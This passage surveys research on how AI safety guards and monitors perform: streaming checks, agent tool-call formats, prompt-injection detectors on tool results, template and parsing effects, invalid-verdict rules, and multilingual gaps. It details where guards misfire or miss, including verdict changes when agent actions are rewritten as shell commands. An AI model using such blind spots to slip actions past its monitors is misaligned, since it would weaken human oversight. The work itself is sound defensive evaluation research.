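Most guards were trained on complete responses, so the partial responses that a streaming guard checks differ from their training data, even though they are shorter. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards at the end of every sentence and counted a safe response as a false alarm if the guard flagged it at any point. The table shows the results, in percentages, on StreamSafe, the paper's own test set of reasoning traces followed by answers.

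| Guard | F1 on complete responses | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8 | 74.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, standard version | 95.3 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| WildGuard | 95.4 | 61.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions | 95.8 | 31.1 | 7.4 |
| SentGuard | 98.7 | 89.8 | about 5 |

(The last figure for SentGuard is calculated from its average over five test sets.) WildGuard and GPT-5.5 are almost equal on complete responses, but WildGuard flagged six times as many safe responses before they were complete. False alarms add up over sentences as they do over windows. Reasoning traces may make this worse, because a safe trace that begins by restating a harmful request can look unsafe until the model decides to refuse.

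SentGuard had an advantage on this test because its developers trained it on material from StreamSafe, including partial responses. Adding the partial responses to its training raised the share of unsafe responses caught within two sentences from 67% to 90% on StreamSafe, and from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gain is more than a threshold shift, since it persists at later sentences. But they report no false alarm rates for this comparison, and a guard that had only become more likely to flag any response, safe or unsafe, would show a similar gain.

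Counting sentences from the start of the response also rewards flags that come too soon. If the harm begins in the fifth sentence, a flag after the second counts as a success. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) from Ant Group points out that in most older test sets, unsafe responses turn harmful near the start. A guard can therefore look fast when it is only reacting to the user's question.

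Ant Group's SingStreamBench benchmark separates these cases. It has 210 manually checked examples and a larger set of 2,428. A language model read each response one sentence at a time and marked the point at which the text so far became unsafe. A good guard flags the response only once it reaches that point. Some examples pair an unsafe question with a safe refusal. Others follow a safe opening with more safe text, or put a long safe passage before the harm.

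The benchmark compares two versions of AUROC. The response-level version uses the highest score in each response and tests whether unsafe responses score higher than safe ones. The token-level version tests whether tokens after the marked point score higher than tokens before it or in safe responses. On the 210 checked examples, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scored 0.962 at the response level and 0.868 at the token level. Ant Group's own probe, SingProbe, scored 0.992 and 0.960. Kelp, another probe trained on the same data, had the best response-level score, 0.994, but only 0.909 at the token level, so an operator who compared only response-level scores would choose Kelp over SingProbe even though it is worse at locating the harm.

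It is also unclear whether a streaming guard should judge the text so far or predict what comes next. Ant Group took 500 safe openings, recorded SingProbe's score at the end of each, and had the main model continue each one eight times. About 2% of continuations became unsafe in the group of openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. A high score on safe text can therefore be a useful warning, even though it counts as an error in a token-level test. Stopping every response in the highest group would still have blocked more safe continuations than unsafe ones.

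### Can one guard handle every kind of input?

An operator could use a separate guard for each kind of input or train one guard on all of them. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in up to five forms: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They then trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on these examples, with an extra objective that rewards the model for representing different forms of the same case similarly.

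The table shows F1 scores in percent on three benchmarks that were not used in training. ATBench contains records of agents using tools, and the other two require a guard to apply a policy supplied with the input.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG, built for agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
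| PolicyGuard, built for policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The same small Qwen3Guard scored 85 on WildGuardTest prompts, so good results on prompts are almost no evidence of good results on agent records. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard's average F1 was only 0.35 points below its base model's. One small model can therefore cover all these inputs reasonably well, but the specialist guards did better on their own benchmarks.

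Most of the improvement on agent records came from training on new kinds of text. With the new data but without the extra objectives, the model scored 46.7 on ATBench, about two thirds of the way from 9.8 to 66.4. This suggests that unfamiliar text was a major cause of the original failure. Pham and colleagues did not vary the length of the records separately, so length may also have contributed. The training may also have taught the model to judge what an agent did as well as what anyone wrote, which a guard for agents has to do. The two policy benchmarks change the rules as well as the form of the text, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of the kind of text.

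Confidence scores were also unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. For the original Qwen3Guard, this gap was 2 to 10 points on prompts and responses but 49 points on ATBench. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would miss many errors on agent records. UniGuard, whose training penalized overconfidence, reduced the gap to 8 points.

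## The same content in another written form: tool calls, markup, templates and verdict parsing

The agent records in the UniGuard tests differ from chat prompts in both content and form. To isolate the effect of form, an experimenter has to write the same content in two forms and compare the verdicts. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this for the actions of AI agents.

### One action in three forms

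Most tests of guards for agents present each action as a JSON record with a tool's name and arguments. Coding agents often have one general tool for shell commands and another for code, and they write each action as a string for one of them. The table shows a harmless hotel booking in each surface form (way of writing the same content).

| Form | Tool the agent calls | What it sends to the tool |
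|---|---|---|
| JSON | `reserve_hotel` | `{"hotel": "Riverside Inn", "nights": 2}` |
| Python | `execute_python` | `reserve_hotel(hotel='Riverside Inn', nights=2)` |
| Shell | `execute_bash` | `reserve_hotel --hotel 'Riverside Inn' --nights 2` |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger drew on TS-Bench, a set of labelled agent steps that *ToolSafe* (2026) introduced. Each step includes the agent's proposed action, usually with a sentence or two of reasoning, and the researchers rewrote only the action.

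A program produced the Python and shell versions, so no language model could change the meaning. The program then parsed each new version back into a tool name and arguments, compared them with the original, and would have left out any step where they differed. Because of this round-trip check, the original label still applies without anyone having to judge the rewritten step again. Of 7,182 steps, 6,764 had arguments that the program could read as JSON, and all of these passed the check.

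The main results cover 1,220 steps from AgentDojo and 718 from AgentHarm. The danger in AgentDojo comes from instructions planted in the data the agent reads, while in AgentHarm it comes from the user's own harmful request.

A guard's verdict can also change for trivial reasons, so the study included two placebo conditions, changes that should not affect the verdict. One added a space at the end of the action. The other left the action alone but added the Python tool's definition to the list of available tools, because the Python version needed that definition too.

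The extra space changed 3.4% of verdicts on AgentDojo for TS-Guard, a guard built for agent steps, and 4.1% for the general model Llama 4 Maverick. It changed none for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The extra tool definition alone raised Llama's recall by 3.7 points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore subtracted the placebo's flip rate from each new form's flip rate. The shell form changed 19.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts on AgentDojo, or 15.6% after the subtraction.

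### False alarms under the shell form

The study's eleven guards are five specialized agent guards, five general models, and a version of Gemini that did not receive the user's request. The table shows the false positive rates of the first ten on AgentDojo, with changes in percentage points.

| Guard | False positive rate, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in recall, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
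| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

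Four of the five specialized guards blocked far more harmless actions when the agent wrote them as shell commands. TS-Guard's false positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. Its recall rose by much less, so its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of safe steps it passes) fell from 0.903 to 0.829.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard became worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones, rather than just more cautious, but the figures don't quite establish that. Balanced accuracy could also fall if the shell form raised all of TS-Guard's scores equally, because the threshold would no longer suit them. Results at several thresholds could distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an operator who kept the usual threshold would get the extra false alarms.

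The shell form raised TS-Guard's false positive rate even on familiar content. The increase was 37.8 points on 4,826 steps from ASB, which the study describes as the guard's home benchmark. After the placebo adjustment, Gemini's flip rate on the same steps was indistinguishable from zero.

StepGuard is the most informative exception. The research group that developed TS-Guard also developed StepGuard, and trained both on JSON. But StepGuard's training data included different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to look at what an action does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the property that made the difference. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were also at a disadvantage because they normally judge whole plans or records of many steps, and they performed poorly here even with JSON. The clearest evidence therefore comes from TS-Guard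 and StepGuard, and of these only TS-Guard was sensitive to form.

The effects on AgentHarm were smaller. The shell form raised the false positive rates of the same four guards by 11 to 17 points, enough to move TS-Guard from fifth to last of eight. Gemini's rate rose by 3.4 points, the largest change in any error rate for the two frontier models, Gemini and Claude. Nemotron's rate fell by 5.8 points with almost no change in recall, so a new form doesn't always make a guard stricter.

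In another version, Gemini wrote the action as a plain English sentence. This changed at most 3% of verdicts beyond the placebo for the guards that read free text. The other four guards need a tool name and arguments as separate fields, and they rejected the sentence without giving a verdict.

### Removing the agent's reasons

Many agents write a short explanation before they act. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted this explanation but left the action unchanged, the effect depended on the guard. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG's false positive rate rose by 11.9 points, Nemotron's by 5.0 and Llama's by 3.6. Claude's fell by 3.2 points with no loss of recall. The explanations in AgentDojo often repeat the planted instruction, so removing them also removed suspicious text from harmless steps.

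Removing the agent's explanation lowered Gemini's recall on AgentHarm by 4.4 points when the user's request was left out of the input, but did not lower it when the request was included. Without the request, Gemini apparently used the explanation to infer what the user wanted. An operator who shortens a guard's input by cutting the request may therefore make the guard more dependent on the agent's own account of its actions. This comparison covered only Gemini, so it doesn't show how the specialized guards use the explanation.

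### Restoring the original form

A 40-line parser can convert the Python and shell versions back into JSON before the guard reads them. The guard then receives its original input, so only random variation can change its verdict. This fix is complete only because the researchers designed the new versions to be reversible.

Real code is much harder to convert because a script may contain loops, combine several commands, or use a value that is unknown until it runs. The shell commands in the test were also unusually simple, each just a tool name followed by its options. A coding agent more often runs ordinary system commands to search files, install packages or start tests, and many of these have no single equivalent JSON tool call. The differences of 21 to 47 points show how sensitive the guards can be, but they don't predict the false positive rate on a particular coding agent.

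The study also used only one writing style for each form and ran each guard once per condition. The shell version kept the values but not their types, so the number of nights in the example above became plain text. These details could affect the size of the changes, but they are unlikely to explain why, out of 868 AgentDojo steps, TS-Guard blocked 196 harmless ones that it had passed before, while Gemini blocked no new ones.

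### Does skill with structured data explain the difference?

General models are trained on a lot of code, which may help them recognize the same action in different notation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found indirect evidence for this in *TraceSafe*. They edited successful records of agents using tools, introducing one of 12 problems into each, such as a leaked password or an invented argument. They tested 13 general models and seven specialized guards on more than 1,000 records.

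Performance on these records correlated at about 0.8 with performance on a test of whether a text agrees with the structured data it describes. It correlated at 0.63 with performance on a coding benchmark, and at only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training). Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that a guard has to parse a tool record correctly before it can judge whether the record is safe.

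The choice of problems probably accounts for part of that correlation. Several of the 12 are structural faults, such as a missing data type or a nonexistent tool name, and finding them is itself a test of structured-data skill. The study also compared models on the same records without rewriting any record in another form. *ToolRosetta* did rewrite the actions, and the general models it tested were mostly stable, as this explanation predicts. StepGuard was equally stable with only 4 billion parameters, so a guard does not need to be a large general model to handle a change of notation.

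In *TraceSafe*, models were more accurate on records with at least 15 steps than on those with five. The researchers suggest that tool definitions, which are dense and always the same, fill most of a short record and a smaller part of a long one. A long record could therefore be easier for a guard than a short one if the added text describes what the agent did.

### Markup, field names and source labels

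Tool results also come in many formats. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested 15 detectors of planted instructions on harmless tool results. It collected them by replaying the correct tool calls from AgentDojo, which returns YAML, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that returns JSON.

False positive rates ranged from zero to more than 90%, and a classifier's rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of benign emails and 0.5% of benign web pages, but 30.1% of benign tool results from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a record that said only that a password had been updated.

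Tool results differ from emails in subject as well as format, so the study also changed the format alone. When it removed the field names from AgentDojo's YAML and kept the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall stayed at about 74%. Stripping the markup from README files lowered ProtectAI v2's false positive rate from 9.8% to 4.2%, a smaller fall than PIGuard's on the same files. The study removed the files' HTML tables, badges and links together, so it is unclear which caused most of the false alarms.

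The detector Sheltron has an extra input for the source of the text. With the label "other", Sheltron wrongly flagged 28.6% of the harmless AgentDojo results and 85.6% of those from τ-bench. Labelling the same text as a tool result reduced these rates to 10.6% and 4.4%. An integration that left the label at "other" would make Sheltron look almost unusable on τ-bench.

Cleaning up the format helped mostly at the detectors' default thresholds. When the study set each threshold to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of planted instructions in AgentDojo results without field names. The cleaner format had lowered PIGuard's scores on harmless text, but it still separated harmless from hostile text poorly. Removing field names also discards information, since a value of 500 means something different under "amount" than under "room".

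Training data may explain some of this sensitivity. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, noticed that formats such as CSV files were rare in the data available for training detectors. They generated 435 additional examples, all of them attacks, in 17 formats, including JSON, Markdown, HTML, XML and tables. Adding only attacks in a rare format could teach a detector that the format itself is suspicious.

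*Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores on every input tested, so the 435 training examples could be one reason for PIGuard's false alarms on README files. No experiment has tested that explanation, and those examples are under 1% of the training set. Comparing the detector with a version trained on an equal number of harmless examples in the same formats would test it directly.

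The form of a detector's training text can matter more than whether that text includes a particular attack. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. The Horizon-Labs detector, which was trained on structured documents and tool results, scored best on both agent benchmarks, although an audit of its main training sources found none of the test attacks.

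### Changing the guard's own template

A guard's input also includes the template around the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guards with seven templates on the same 1,445 prompts. Six came from guard developers, and the seventh was a minimal generic template. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Guard | With its own template | Lowest of seven | Highest of seven | Range in points |
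|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

None of the five guards did best with its own template. The differences for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian are probably too small to matter. Young's main test appears to have used the guards' own templates too, and its accuracies differ from those in the table by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Running the same guard twice could therefore explain much of a one-point range, but not ShieldGemma's 20.7-point range.

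Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the generic template weakened ShieldGemma's ability to recognize harm or made it less likely to flag prompts in general. About 65% of the prompts were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 65%, better than ShieldGemma did with that template. Most of the harmful prompts were deliberate attacks, so the ranges could be different for ordinary requests.

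Small changes to the instructions can affect general models just as much. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked several models to answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag", then swapped the letters. On XSTest, the swap reduced the share of safe prompts that Llama 3.1 flagged from 97% to 33%. Rewording the policy without swapping the letters reduced it to 49%. Qwen2.5's rate stayed between 16% and 24% under the same changes.

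Swapping the letters changed Gemma 2's main type of error from false alarms to misses. On an ethics benchmark, the share of safe items it wrongly flagged fell from 26% to 4%, while the share of unsafe items it missed rose from 6% to 46%. An operator who knew only the first result would expect too many false alarms and might raise the threshold, which would make the model miss even more unsafe items.

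Template wording also affects safety tests that use a language model as the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave the same judge 12 prompts for rating other models' answers. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Differences in phrasing alone accounted for up to 20.1 percentage points of that range. If such a judge supplied the labels for a guard benchmark, rewording its prompt could change the guard's measured error rates even if the guard stayed the same.

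The answers a model can choose from also affect how often it wrongly flags harmless records. In *TraceSafe*, the general model Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 86% of them when it had to answer safe or unsafe, but only 16% when it could choose between "benign" and four named kinds of problem. Llama-3B did worse with the same five options, rejecting every harmless record, compared with 85% to 90% when it had two.

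Guards that receive the same instructions may still need different special tokens. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) used one set of instructions for all its guards but added special start and end tokens for Llama Guard 3 and 4, as Meta's documentation requires. A test that omits such tokens measures the guard in a format its developers did not intend.

### Reading the verdict from the wrong place

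A guard can classify an input correctly and still get the wrong score if the software misreads its output. Comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the next token works only if the verdict comes next.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that one of their guards writes two line breaks before its verdict. When their program looked for the verdict in the first position, it recorded a block rate of zero, although the guard blocked almost everything.

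The usual score formula hides this mistake because it uses only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose that at the first position a line break has a probability of 99.96%, "safe" 0.03% and "unsafe" 0.01%. The score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25, which looks like a fairly confident "safe" verdict. The score would also be 0.25 if "safe" had a probability of 75% and "unsafe" 25%.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of the two labels and report the average total for every run. If the total is far from 1, they treat the result as a formatting error. In the example the total is 0.0004, so the error would be obvious. They also found that a token can include the space before a word, so "unsafe" with and without a leading space may be different tokens. A program that looks up the wrong one will read the wrong probability.

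A program that reads a classifier's written answer may not find a verdict in it. Young's software searched outputs for phrases such as "Safety: Unsafe", yes-or-no tags, and words that suggest a refusal. Between 13% and 21% of the Nemotron guard's outputs in the template test did not match any of these. In the main test, about 14% of that guard's outputs, and 11% of an older Granite Guardian's, were long answers to the user's request instead of verdicts. If the software has no rule for such an answer, it uses a default, which either allows or blocks the request.

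### Reasoning that uses up the output limit

In Leong's tests, three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave no valid scores under a limit of 16 tokens. Leong then varied the limit for o3. Half of o3's scores on harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but on harmful prompts with an attack string attached, it took a limit of 117 tokens for half to be valid.

With a limit of 80 tokens, o3 would return a valid score for most harmless prompts but for fewer than half of the harmful ones. A developer who tested the limit only on everyday questions would probably think it was high enough. The harmful prompts were also longer and contained unusual text, so Leong could not tell whether o3 needed more tokens because of the harmful content, the length or the attack string. Both thresholds may be different for other models or instructions.

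### What an invalid verdict counts as

An invalid verdict is an output that is empty or that software can't read as safe or unsafe. Evaluators can count it as safe, as unsafe or as an error, or they can leave it out. This choice can change a guard's published score by more than the difference between two guards' scores.

Chen and colleagues counted invalid verdicts as errors in the LongGuard test, which hid short harmful passages in long safe texts. At 32,768 words, 39.71% of WildGuard's verdicts were invalid, as were 36.03% of NemotronGuard V3's, 7.45% of NemotronGuard V2's and 6.50% of gpt-oss-safeguard's. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard always gave readable verdicts, but they missed many harmful texts at this length.

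WildGuard's published results are detailed enough to estimate its scores under other rules. The test had 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe texts at this length, so an invalid-verdict rate of 39.71% means 1,509 invalid verdicts. WildGuard correctly flagged only two unsafe texts, while 689 safe texts counted as false alarms. A guard that flags almost no unsafe text is unlikely to flag much safe text, so nearly all of the 689 were probably invalid verdicts. That leaves about 820 invalid verdicts on unsafe texts.

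| Rule for invalid verdicts | Unsafe recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as an error (the LongGuard rule) | 0.1% | 43% | 24% |
| Count as unsafe | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| Count as safe | 0.1% | about 0% | 42% |
| Leave out | 0.1% | about 0% | 40% |

The guard's outputs are identical in all four rows. Counting invalid verdicts as unsafe gives the highest accuracy and seems to restore much of the lost recall, but WildGuard produced no valid verdict on any of the texts responsible for the gain. Excluding invalid verdicts makes the guard appear to raise no false alarms, but only on the 60% of texts that received a valid verdict.

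The rule can also change how classifiers rank. Under the LongGuard rule, NemotronGuard V3's recall at this length was 17%, compared with 33% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Counting invalid verdicts as unsafe would raise NemotronGuard's recall to at least 46%, because at least 634 of its invalid verdicts must have been on unsafe texts. Qwen3Guard's recall would stay the same. NemotronGuard would then rank higher on recall, but with a false positive rate of 46%, compared with Qwen3Guard's 5%.

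For gpt-oss-safeguard the effect is smaller but still matters. Its recall at the longest length was 69%, and it returned 247 invalid verdicts. If all of those were on unsafe texts, it wrongly labeled only 20% of the unsafe texts "safe", and a retry or a higher output limit might recover the other missed texts. If they were all on safe texts, recovering them would not improve recall.

In a deployed system, the same choice determines whether the text gets through. Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures of the monitor. Leaving them out of a test is especially misleading when they are more common on harmful inputs, as they were with o3, because the remaining sample then contains too few of those inputs.

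Verdicts with a middle level also need a rule for whether that level counts as safe or unsafe. *ToolSafe* reports a loose mode that treats potentially harmful steps as safe, and in this mode TS-Guard's recall on AgentDojo was 53%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted the middle level as unsafe and measured 88% recall on the AgentDojo steps they could rewrite. The two sets of steps may not match exactly, and the rule can also change which steps count as truly unsafe, so the 35-point difference does not measure the effect of the counting rule alone.

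## Languages, translation and mixed-language text

A program can confirm that a rewritten tool call still has the same content, but translation has no equally reliable check. If a guard flags a request in English but not in Swahili, the guard may be worse at Swahili, or the translation may have changed the request's meaning.

### How multilingual test sets are made

Researchers get non-English test items by translating English ones, by adapting them to a local culture, or by collecting text that native speakers wrote. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. Native speakers wrote all the items in eight, two were full translations from English, two were machine-generated, and the other 25 combined methods. Only seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages,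 meaning those with little digital text to train on. Bengali often counts as one, though it has about 230 million native speakers. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, made one of the main translated test sets. They had GPT-4o translate WildGuardTest from English into 16 other languages, criticize each translation and revise it, which gave about 29,000 items. Every translation kept the label of its English original. The items are the same in every language, so if a guard scores lower in Thai than in German, the gap can't be due to different questions.

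Speakers of each language then checked 50 translations, about half from the test set and the rest from PolyGuard's training data. They scored translation quality at 81 out of 100 on average, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. They also labelled both the original and the translation as safe or harmful. The majority label rarely changed between the two versions, with an agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The same raters judged both versions, which makes a match more likely. Raters often disagreed with each other about the label, whatever the language, with an agreement of only 0.46 on the same scale.

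*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that translated benchmarks inherit the harm structure of their English source. Even a perfect translation therefore tests only harms that someone thought of in English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a ten-language benchmark made by removing sentences tied to Chinese culture and then translating the rest. The paper acknowledges that the translated sentences may not represent harm in other cultures.

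Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined all three methods to produce *LinguaSafe*, a set of 45,000 items in 12 languages for testing chat models. In samples of 500 items, plain machine translation had an error rate of 71% for Bengali and 36% for Malay. After a language model had assessed and refined the translations and people had corrected them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. In a benchmark that skipped those steps, many of a guard's apparent errors could be translation errors.

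LinguaSafe's native items came from forums, social media and similar sources, so they are closer to how people write. But the items differ between languages, so a lower score in Thai than in Korean may only mean that the Thai items were harder. Ning and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and another guard, MD-Judge, to select the harmful native text. Harmful posts that both guards miss are probably absent, so the native items would overstate the recall of either guard.

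### Languages a guard was and wasn't trained on

Kumar and colleagues compared guards on the same benchmarks in English and in other languages, pooling the other languages into one score. The table shows F1 in percent. Google Translate produced the non-English versions of OpenAI Moderation, while MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts and their human translations into nine languages.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation, English | OpenAI Moderation, other languages | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages |
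|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 79.9 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 38.5 |
| DuoGuard | 70.9 | 49.4 | 89.2 | 41.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.4 | 68.1 | 82.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.7 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 74.4 | 69.5 | 93.9 | 86.4 |

MD-Judge did better than Llama Guard 3 in English on both test sets but far worse in other languages, so a company that needs a guard for several languages would choose the wrong one if it relied on an English benchmark. PolyGuard's score on MultiJail combines five languages it was trained on (Arabic, Chinese, Italian, Korean and Thai) with four it was not trained on (Bengali, Javanese, Swahili and Vietnamese). The pooled score could hide a large difference between the two groups.

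Kumar and colleagues also report a much steeper fall on XSafety, where Llama Guard 3's F1 dropped from 61 in English to 26 in other languages. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) tested the same guard on XSafety and found an average of 62 across five languages including English, and 61 across three others. The two sets of results can't both be accurate measures of how well Llama Guard 3 handles these languages. Differences in labelling are a likely cause of the discrepancy, because Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the prompts.

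Yang and colleagues trained a guard called MrGuard on safety data in English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. For each benchmark, they report results separately for these languages and for three others. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Guard | RTP-LX, MrGuard's training languages | RTP-LX, other languages | MultiJail, MrGuard's training languages | MultiJail, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
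| MrGuard | 91.0 | 86.9 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| GuardReasoner | 78.5 | 61.4 | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| WildGuard | 65.4 | 34.3 | 74.8 | 50.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 78.9 | 75.3 |

The unseen languages in RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, are French, Hindi and Swahili. MrGuard scored only four points lower on them than on the group of languages that includes English, while WildGuard and GuardReasoner scored 31 and 17 points lower. Those two guards had safety training entirely in English, so for them the comparison is between a group that includes English and one that doesn't. "Unseen" refers only to safety training, and the underlying general model may have been trained on plenty of French.

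Bansal and Mishra (2025) give results for individual languages in *CREST*. They built a small encoder on a model pretrained in 100 languages, then trained it on Aegis 2.0 in 13 of them. They tested it on six English benchmarks machine-translated into 11 languages outside those 13. The table shows F1 in percent for the larger version of CREST.

| Language | Average of six benchmarks | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 |
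|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 90.1 | 82.2 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 88.8 | 83.7 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 89.0 | 82.6 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 86.9 | 79.8 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 85.3 | 80.2 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 88.6 | 78.3 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 86.0 | 80.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

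CREST's average score fell by at most four points in any new language. This understates the losses because the average includes HarmBench, where a guard can improve its score just by flagging more. CREST scored higher on HarmBench in six of the new languages than in English. On Aegis 2.0, which includes safe items, it scored lower than in English in all 11 new languages, by up to seven points. CREST may be flagging text more readily in unfamiliar languages, which would explain both results, but confirming this would require false positive rates for each language.

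Training a classifier on a related language can work almost as well as training it on the language itself. A version of CREST trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a version trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi. But all the training and testing used machine-translated text, which may make languages more alike than they are in real use.

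Results are less consistent on text not originally written in English. On IndicSafe, a collection with region-specific labels, the larger CREST scored 81.8 on the original Indic text and 84.9 on an English translation. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, another culturally specific set, it scored only 56.8, while the smaller CREST scored 69.4. Choosing between the two versions based on translated benchmarks would have been a mistake for that kind of content.

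Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on toxic text from several countries. PolyGuard caught 46% of the toxic items in a set of Thai tweets and 65% in a Ukrainian set, although its training data included Thai but not Ukrainian. Llama Guard 3 caught 12% and 10%, respectively. The sets differ in content and in their definitions of toxicity, so policy shift probably explains part of these low figures. Still, training a guard on a language doesn't guarantee that it will recognize what people in that country consider toxic.

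Human labels can also be unreliable in low-resource languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared a Qwen guard's verdicts on chatbot answers with human labels, using 50 prompts in each language. The verdicts matched the labels for all 50 prompts in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. But the annotators read every answer in Korean translation, so some of the disagreement in Swahili could come from the translation. The sample is also small, and the true agreement rate in Swahili could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

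### IndicGuard's small gap

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a 4-billion-parameter guard in English and ten Indic languages, with about 25,000 examples in each. On prompts, its F1 was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the Indic languages, a gap of 0.012, which is far smaller than most of those above. The gap on responses was 0.010.

The training and test data both come from one NVIDIA safety collection, which Bramhecha and colleagues translated into the other languages with Google Translate. The test items therefore share their subjects, labelling rules and translation style with the training examples. The result is good evidence that training in a language can remove most of the gap on this kind of text, but weak evidence about messages that people in Chennai or Lahore write themselves.

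*HaloGuard 1.0* tests its guard on PolyGuard's 17 languages. This separates training from testing somewhat better because the training data and PolyGuard's test set, though both translated from English, have different English sources and went through different translation processes.

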